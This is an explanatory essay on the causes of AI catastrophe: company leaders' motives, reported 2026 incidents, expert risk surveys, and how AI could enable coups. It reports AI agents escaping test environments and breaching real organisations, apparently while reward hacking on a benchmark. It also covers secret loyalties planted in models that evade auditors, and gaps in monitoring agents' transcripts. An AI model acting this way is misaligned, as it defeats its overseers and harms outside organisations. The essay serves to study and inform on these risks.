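| Money | Yes | If a disaster or a bad reputation would cost more | Only for a good price |
| Curiosity | Yes | Reluctantly, if research can go on meanwhile | Yes, if there is a place on the team |
| Belief in the benefits | Yes | If a disaster would cost more than the wait | Yes |

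All five motives lead to building AGI, so building it is no evidence for any of them over the others. Delays are slightly better evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that we think a company is equally likely to have frightened leaders or leaders who care mostly about money. If frightened leaders would order a six-week delay 80% of the time and the others 40%, seeing the delay raises the probability that the leaders are frightened from 50% to 67%. If leaders who care mostly about money would order it 60% of the time because investors like caution, the probability rises only to 57%. A leader can also have several of these motives at once.

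A company that delays a release by six weeks also has not shown that it would wait a year. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits are great, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China, and complains that the second essay mentions international coordination only sparingly. If fear of authoritarian states is the main obstacle to a pause, a leader with that fear should be pressing hard for such a deal. Amodei's September plan did include one, as its last step.

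The last column of the table best separates the wish for control from the other motives, but there is little evidence on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any project with similar values and a concern for safety that came close to building AGI first. It has never done so, although it could argue that no project has yet met those conditions. The closest case came in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea. In 2017 Musk stopped funding OpenAI when the other founders would not give him control, but he could fairly say that they were no longer offering him the charity he had agreed to fund.

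Accepting a regulator is a weaker version of the same test, because it means letting someone else make some of the decisions. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the release of dangerous models and limit the training of the most powerful ones. The law would apply to Anthropic too. On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

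Critics suspect that Anthropic expects to help write the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public, and one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching this debate closely and distrusts the industry. The companies' response to a law they did not draft, and that made them lose their lead, would be much better evidence of their motives than any essay.

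## What do AI incidents and expert surveys show so far?

Company leaders' motives can help explain why people build dangerous AI, but incidents are better evidence of what goes wrong afterwards. Since late 2025, companies have published detailed accounts of several incidents. In the best-known cases, AI models broke into other organisations' computers, though none of these came close to a catastrophe. In one case the people using the model wanted it to break in, but in some others the people in charge did not want this to happen.

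### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Companies run such tests to find out what a model could do if someone misused it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased internal research model.

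OpenAI did not intend the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and that OpenAI denied the agents had any malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the incident told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to do well on the test in a way their makers did not want. This is misalignment, and therefore technical error, like the boat that circled for points instead of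 finishing the race.

Human decisions also contributed. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident. OpenAI therefore had a safeguard that would probably have worked, but was not using it on its research systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only when it asked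 Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Perrow's theory fits part of this, since hundreds of agents sharing the same systems can interact in ways nobody planned. But OpenAI had weeks to respond to the warnings, so the delay is more like NASA's tolerance of damaged O-rings. OpenAI's staff may also have got used to harmless escapes.

To test that explanation, outsiders would need to study May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only 7 to 13 July. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They could study what the agents did, but the public mostly depends on OpenAI to explain why people missed the warnings. OpenAI published embarrassing facts, which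 makes its account more credible than the official reports on ship collisions, but it also chose the dates that outsiders would examine.

The evidence that competition contributed is circumstantial. OpenAI was in a race, which gives a company reason to put off securing its research systems. Investigators of the Uber crash learned why engineers had switched off the emergency brake, and a similar finding about OpenAI's missing guardrails would be much stronger evidence.

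### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributes the breaches to mistakes people made in configuring the tests. On that account they were an operating error, like the wrong switch setting at Baikonur. A model that attacks a practice target as instructed can harm a real company if the test connects it to one by mistake.

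The models' own behaviour may have caused other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so one careless management team cannot explain them all. The companies train models in similar ways, so they may share a technical problem. They also compete with one another, so rivalry could produce the same pattern by making them careless.

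### A spying campaign

People intended the harm in the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

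Anthropic's protections against misuse failed, but the model largely did what the hackers wanted. Some of its mistakes helped the victims. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Technical errors had also protected Aum Shinrikyo's intended victims.

Even here, it is unclear whether the motive was a desire for power. States spy to gain an advantage over others and because they fear what others are planning, and the same stolen documents can serve both purposes. Rivalry between states is therefore a likely background cause, but competition between AI companies played no obvious part in the hackers' decision. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it published too few technical details for others to check its account.

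| Incident | What people intended | What failed | Was competitive pressure a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | To measure the models' hacking ability | Alignment, isolation of the tests, response to warnings | Possibly; the evidence is circumstantial |
| Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed July 2026 | To measure the models' hacking ability | Configuration of the tests | Possibly; the evidence is circumstantial |
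| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | To steal information | Protection against misuse | Probably between states, not between AI companies |

Two of these three cases began with error, but they are weak evidence of how common each cause is, since we know about them only because companies noticed them and chose to publish them. Databases cover many more cases.

### How databases record intent

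The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near-harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from published documents, including risks that have never happened. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies each risk once by subject, such as privacy or weapons, and separately by cause. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A related MIT project, the AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database into the same categories.

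Slattery and colleagues classified 35% of the 777 risks in the repository's first version, from 2024, as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The remaining descriptions did not make the intent clear. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A risk that many writers describe appears many times, so the 2024 percentages reflect how often writers described each kind of risk, not how often either kind happens.

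The coding also does not separate the desire for power from technical error. Slattery and colleagues call a harm intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and they apply this to AI systems as well as to people. A coder could therefore record the Hugging Face intrusion as intentional, because the agents broke in as a step towards their goal, although no human wanted them to. Even when a person intends the harm, the motive often has little to do with power, as when someone clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of money.

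Databases of real incidents have their own bias, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and had a reason to report. Fraud victims often have a reason to report, while a company whose model misbehaves in a private test has reasons to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 deliberate harms and 100 internal errors occur in a year, and the public hears about 40 of the harms and five of the errors. Deliberate harms would make up 89% of the database but only half of the incidents that occurred.

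The bias can also run toward errors, because companies can find their own errors in their records, while good spies avoid leaving traces. Publicity about one incident may also prompt companies to disclose others. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but it disclosed them nine days after OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic may have looked for similar cases, or found it easier to admit them once a rival had done so.

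Incident databases rarely record a race between companies or one company's gradual, legal rise to dominance, because neither is itself an incident, though such a race may have contributed to many. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask what "motives" drove the AI's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. That would help to distinguish misaligned models from badly configured tests. Investigators would also need to ask why managers had accepted the risk, as the Challenger commission did.

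### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Because the incident records are so poor, some researchers ask experts for their judgement instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions several times and can change their answers after reading the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 took part in all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks from the MIT repository, and experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about.

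MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the five years from 2025 to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

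The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for six of the risks, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets where Saeri and colleagues reported one. They reported that the chance for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%.

| Risk | No new mitigation | Pragmatic mitigation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
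| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | – |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The rest were between 5% and 10%, including lack of capability or robustness (AI that fails to work reliably), the category closest to ordinary technical error.

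Misalignment is missing from the study's list of the five most severe risks, although it had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, which is on the list. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity across all five levels of harm, which favours risks that are likely to do serious but not catastrophic damage. The ranking is therefore misleading for anyone mostly worried about catastrophe.

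People who blame the desire for power can find support in these figures. Weapons and cyberattacks, the category most clearly about deliberate harm, came within half a point of the top. Power centralization fell by a smaller proportion than the other risks in the table for which both figures are available. One expert called it perhaps the most persistent risk because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts could name three main worries from the whole list, the two most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralization (23.5%). People who blame error or rivalry can also cite the scores, since misalignment and competitive dynamics each scored about as high as power centralization.

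### Why the Delphi figures do not settle the question

The categories overlap too much to compare intent with error. Saeri and colleagues defined weapons and cyberattacks as harm in which a person uses AI as a weapon. They defined dangerous capabilities as harm from what AI can do, whether through malicious people, misaligned systems or unintended failures. They accept that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both. The risk with the highest score therefore combines deliberate harm with error. They defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems", so a resulting disaster would be a technical error with a structural cause.

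Experts also interpreted the categories differently. One gave unfair discrimination a high rating partly because governments were choosing to use biased AI against minorities, though most people would associate that category with faulty data rather than deliberate harm. Some of those who rated misalignment argued that current AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from the human values built into it, so they might blame people for an event that another expert would call misalignment.

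The percentages cannot be shares of one total, because eighteen risks of at least 10% each add up to at least 180%. If the risks were independent, 18 risks of exactly 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be only slightly higher than that of the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask for a combined probability and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

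Power centralization is also an outcome, not a motive. Experts rated the chance that AI would concentrate power and resources in certain groups and increase inequality. That could happen because someone wanted to rule, and the category presumably includes AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize the state illegitimately. It could also happen because only a few companies can afford the largest computers. Saeri and colleagues found that experts mostly attributed the persistence of these risks to economies of scale, advantages that build on themselves, and links between commercial and political power. C. S. Lewis's argument that some people can come to rule others without craving power applies here. The desire for power may also lie behind weapons, disinformation and the race between developers, so its share can't be measured from a single row.

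The smaller fall for power centralization has several possible explanations. Experts may have thought that the problem was hard to solve, or that useful measures were already under way for the other risks. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. They described pragmatic measures so briefly that different experts probably imagined different policies, and they did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, which are the most important questions for policy.

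MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to solve problems such as competition between countries and market concentration, and that competition policy and worker protections may also be necessary. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the wider public the most exposed.

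All the figures are beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Most of these catastrophes have never happened, so the experts had no record to check their estimates against, and they disagreed especially strongly about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others in the field. Only nine of the experts who named their employer worked for a leading AI company. The last round ended in November 2025, months before the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts might now give misalignment a higher figure, or they might decide that weak security was the main problem.

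The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the top risks firmly. The interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, a range that includes the average for every other risk in the table. The interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it does not account for errors that most experts share.

### Other surveys

The Delphi figures look higher than most estimates of AI risk because of the study's threshold for catastrophe. A financial loss of over $100 billion would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the limit at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, which is much closer to Grey and Segerie's definition. Forecasters in those tournaments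 put the chance by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Risk estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at about 0.4%. Specialists know more about AI, but people who think it is very dangerous are also more likely to study its risks. Superforecasters' good record on elections and wars may not carry over to a technology without precedent, so neither group's estimate is clearly more reliable.

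A survey by the research group AI Impacts asked more directly about causes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, surveyed in late 2023. False information was the most widespread worry, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A smaller share said the same of an AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. The researchers were therefore more widely concerned about harmful uses of AI than about misalignment, but people can be very concerned about something they think is likely and only moderately harmful.

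Grace and her colleagues also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The difference may be partly random, since only 149 people answered the general question, but naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This five-point difference is as large as the gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics in the Delphi study.

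## How could advanced AI let a few people seize power?

The experts in the Delphi study rated the centralization of power by AI among the more likely catastrophes. Until now, anyone trying to take over a country has needed help from thousands of others. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on general strike, officials ignored his orders and the central bank would not give him money, so he fled within a week. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the secret police tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops would not attack the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed in three days.

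An officer's refusal does not always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and sent other units, but it still needed commanders who would obey.

Ball (2026) describes the same dependence in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives his own views. A state relies on soldiers and police for force, officials for administration, and taxes on people's work for revenue, so its rulers need the cooperation of many people who could withhold it. AI could remove all three needs if machines did the fighting and the paperwork and data centres earned the revenue.

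In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think such AI would make coups easier by giving leaders AI staff loyal only to them, by allowing AI systems to have secret loyalties, and by giving a few people exclusive access to the strongest systems.

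### Staff who never refuse

Human staff owe loyalty to the law, their families and their consciences as well as to their boss. A developer could train an AI system to obey only one person, then run as many copies as its computers allow. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about armies. If drones and robots replaced soldiers and obeyed a head of state, no soldiers would be left to refuse an illegal command. They expect armies to be cautious about such weapons, but think competition with other countries could rush them.

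A leader could also gain a lot of power without controlling the army. Loyal AI in government offices could watch opponents, censor the press and find pretexts for prosecutions. Strikes would put little pressure on the leader if AI could do the strikers' work. Dictators usually have to reward and fear the supporters who helped them take power, but after a coup, a new ruler could replace those supporters with AI.

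For a few people to seize power this way, AI would have to do whole jobs, not just most of each job. A drone force that still needs human mechanics and fuel drivers depends on people who can refuse to help. The machines would also have to obey one person, which means that legislators, judges and senior officers must have failed to require otherwise. But a plotter would not have to replace a whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in 2014 that this happens because soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them try to join whichever side they expect to win.

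AI companies are probably the best place to watch AI replace staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People at the companies still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect them to hand those decisions to AI too, because every step that waits for a person slows down a company in a race.

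If advanced AI could replace a company's staff, they would lose one way to stop its leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff helped get him back by threatening to leave. Staff could use the same threat against a leader who planned something illegal, but only while the company needs them.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. People would at least have a chance to object if they knew that an army's robots obeyed only the president. But robots with a secret loyalty would follow the law and pass their tests until they had an opportunity to act.

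Such a loyalty could spread because every copy of a system shares it and AI systems help build their successors. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a chief executive who tells the company's AI staff to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to the one after it, and eventually the state buys a descendant to run its weapons. This could happen without any human employee knowing. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, Davidson puts the threshold for catastrophe at the point where AI matches human experts at AI research. He is especially worried about a model that always pursues its hidden goal, because it would need no password that testers might discover.

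*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, states that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models whose files are public. These loyalties can get past auditors who see only a model's answers. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues sort them by how broadly they apply, from one chosen trigger that sets off one fixed action to a model that uses its own judgement about when to act and what to do. A coup would need something near the broad end, because no plotter could write down every step beforehand.

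Kwon and colleagues also cite a widely used model that regularly looked up one person's views before answering some political questions. They apparently mean Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which users noticed searching for Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said that the model, having no opinions of its own, had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If so, this was a technical error that looked like loyalty to Musk. Users could see the searches, so the behavior was not secret, but outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of what caused it.

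Better-hidden loyalties would be hard to find. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also calculate that people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, so people read about one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues worry that misaligned agents could sabotage the training of their successors, but a person giving the agents secret orders could exploit the same gap in oversight.

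People might plant a secret loyalty for many reasons. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences, lists states that want intelligence or an advantage over rivals, terrorists with a political cause, and employees motivated by a grievance, ideology or foreign money. Only some of these want power. Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), is most concerned about states and the leaders of AI companies. Senior executives have direct access to the training systems and can use models without the usual safeguards. A chief executive may also be the boss of the security staff who might catch an employee tampering with a model.

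A plotter would face technical problems too. The AI's loyalty to the plotter would have to survive later training, stay hidden for months or years, and then work at the right moment in a situation nobody could rehearse. A mistake could expose the plot, so errors could protect the public as they did against Aum Shinrikyo, though relying on them would be unwise.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

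Davidson and his co-authors write that a leading AI project could run millions of superintelligent systems at once, and that in the extreme case all of them might work for one person. A rough calculation shows how numbers this large could be possible by 2030. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would probably be able to use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations to train a model by then. Over 100 days, that would take computers performing about 2.3 × 10²² calculations a second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged in 2020 that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. At that rate, the same computers could run about 23 million copies of a system that matched a human brain. Running 168 hours a week, the copies would do the work of nearly 100 million people with 40-hour weeks.

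The exact figure is unreliable, but even if each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power, there would be 23,000 copies doing the work of about 100,000 people. One person could still direct a very large staff in secret.

For a few people to have such systems to themselves, one project would need a long lead, or a government would have to merge the leading projects into one. Davidson and his co-authors think AI could create a long lead by doing AI research itself. If two companies were three months apart and AI then made research ten times faster, the leader would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace in those three months. A few people inside the project would also need to keep its best systems from everyone else, which they could justify on grounds of security or cost.

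A company might even withhold a powerful model for good reasons. Anthropic held back its Mythos model out of caution, but a company that withholds a dangerous model from the public is also the only one that can use it. This problem becomes more serious as models become more capable, whatever the company intends.

### Heads of state, officers and company leaders

The easiest way for someone to seize power depends on what they already control.

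| Who | How AI could help | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Loyal AI replaces officials and soldiers, and advises on how to weaken courts and elections | Legislators and judges, while the leader still needs human staff |
| Military officials | Autonomous weapons carry out orders that human units might refuse | Other commanders, or weapons that reject illegal orders |
| Company leaders | Secret loyalties in systems sold to the state, hacking of military systems, or new weapons built without human workers | Auditors, the state's own experts, and rivals with equally good AI |

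A head of state has the simplest route to seizing power because much of it may look legal. The law already gives such a leader authority over the army and the civil service, so putting AI loyal to the leader into both could pass for modernisation. There might be no single day when a coup clearly happened. A general would have to act more openly, but would need fewer accomplices than in the past.

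Company leaders have no army, so they would have to take control of the state's weapons or build their own. Davidson and his co-authors think very capable AI could do either. Hacking autonomous weapons seems quicker, if the state has already bought enough of them. Building weapons would take factories, materials and time, and other people might notice, even if AI designed everything and robots did the work.

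### Where the desire for power comes in

A coup could begin with a leader who did not set out to seize power. Davidson and his co-authors argue that leaders may want loyal AI for ordinary reasons. A president may be tired of officials who delay every policy, a general may want units that respond quickly, and a chief executive may want to stop leaks. They might consider seizing power only when they see a clear chance of success.

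Suppose a president values ruling for life at 100, staying in office under the present rules at 70, and going to prison after a failed coup at 0. The president will prefer a coup only if its chance of success is above 70%. If the chance is 20% with human soldiers, the president won't attempt one. If loyal AI raises the chance to 80%, the president will. The desire for power is the same in both cases. Both the desire and the AI pass the but-for test, because the coup would not happen if either were missing.

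Fear can lead people to seize power, as ambition can, and it can also drive a race to build AI. If two company leaders each had AI systems strong enough for a coup and distrusted each other, as OpenAI's founders did in 2017, each would have a reason to move first, even without wanting to rule. Neither could easily prove that they weren't planning a coup.

### Losing power to nobody in particular

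Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a coup and "without any coordinated power-seeking". They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to function. The second reason is harder to see because it has always been true.

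Kulveit and colleagues use taxes as an example. States that live on their citizens' taxes have reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI, every state would be in a position similar to that of the oil states. Police and soldiers also limit what rulers can do because they can refuse orders, and AI would remove that limit.

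In this account, competition drives the change. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that lets faster AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist these pressures to lose their positions to those who don't. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so preventing misalignment would not be enough to stop it.

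This is a purely structural cause, which is a problem for writers who think the desire for power is always the root cause. But some people might still gain power. Someone would own the AI companies and command the AI police, and if the systems obeyed them, a small group would rule even if its members had never planned to. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise, and that owners who tried would lose to those who didn't. They also admit that governments may adopt AI partly because they expect it to give them more control than human officials allow, so the desire for power plays a part in their account too.

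The comparison with oil states is suggestive but incomplete. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Strong institutions might similarly protect other countries, at least for a time. However, no modern state has ever managed without most of its people, and Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in its army.

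A gradual loss of influence could also make a coup easier. The fewer people a state needs, the fewer a plotter has to win over or replace, so decades of sensible decisions to automate could make it possible for one ambitious person to seize the country.

### How likely is anyone to succeed?

Everything Davidson and his co-authors describe depends on AI far more capable than any in use today. Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, armies still consist mostly of people, and even the AI companies leave their most important decisions to human executives. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so during poorly supervised tests, and those break-ins fell far short of outwitting an army. Robots that could replace infantry would take years to manufacture in large numbers, however quickly AI could design them.

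Davidson and his co-authors reply that safeguards must be ready before such systems exist, because someone who already has the systems will have little reason to accept new limits. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect AI to build its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Companies have an interest in impressing investors, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But the safeguards are fairly cheap, so even a modest chance that the companies are right would make an early start worthwhile.

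Rivals are a more serious obstacle to a coup. Several companies have models of similar strength, and governments have courts, armies and intelligence services. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, and notes that other countries could check even the United States after the Cold War. His assumption describes the present well, but it concerns the whole world, and a coup needs to succeed in only one country. If that country were the United States or China, the new ruler would control much of the world's most advanced AI.

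Having several companies with similarly capable AI protects people against exclusive access better than against the other two dangers. A president who fills the civil service with loyal AI does not need better models than anyone else. An AI system with secret loyalties does not need to be more capable than its rivals either, as long as customers trust it. If a few models dominated the market, one hidden loyalty could reach many institutions at once, including those that are supposed to resist a coup.

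Bales adds that AI could lead to catastrophe even if power stays divided. Disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and easier access to weapons could worsen one another until together they did far more harm than they would have done separately. He claims only that this is plausible enough to study. Even so, the possibility weakens the idea that a world of many competing powers would be safe.

Giving everyone the strongest AI could help people defend themselves against a few who try to seize power, but it could also help a future Asahara. OpenAI moved some way toward wide access when it published new principles on 26 April 2026. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that the company promised to distribute the technology widely so that a few companies would not control it. Ball thinks a society has lost its balance if one company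 or small group can dominate it, or if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people.

Davidson and his co-authors would share the strongest AI capabilities with several independent bodies rather than with everyone, so that those who must check a president or an AI company are not hopelessly outmatched. For example, a parliament's auditors could have a powerful model for examining code that is not released to the public. This seems better than access for all, though it depends on choosing bodies that are truly independent of one another.

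### Remedies, and how many exist

The simplest remedy is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, takes this approach. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and that Claude should refuse as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It lists a takeover by a group of people, including Anthropic's own staff, among the worst possible outcomes. Claude is meant to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the people involved to account.

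The rule covers only the Claude models on general sale, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution does not say who may change it or who must approve a change. A leader planning a coup could therefore begin by rewriting the rule and retraining the model. Pistillo and colleagues also stress that no company can guarantee that its agents are aligned. A technical error in training could therefore disable a safeguard against people who want power.

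OpenAI gives its models less freedom to judge. Its Model Spec, the public document on how they should behave, forbids uses that undermine human autonomy or people's part in civic life. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to decide which instructions to obey by their effect on society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is reasonable, since an AI that often overruled people for the good of society would itself hold a worrying amount of power. But a model that obeys every instruction that breaks no specific rule gives little protection against a tyrant clever enough to work around the rules. Anthropic tries to solve this by having Claude refuse to take part in a power grab while not resisting people's efforts to correct or shut it down. This has the same weakness as General Xu's refusal, which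 is that someone else may be willing to do the job.

OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Publishing such rules lets outsiders complain when a model breaks them. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany calls Anthropic's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency. Kwon and colleagues agree that publicity and market pressure may deal with loyalties that a company admits to, but they think secret loyalties need technical solutions, such as tests of a model's internals and ways to remove any loyalties found. Davidson and colleagues also want independent teams to examine the training data and code. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues were still setting out the research needed to learn how well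 existing defences work, so a clean audit could not yet prove much.

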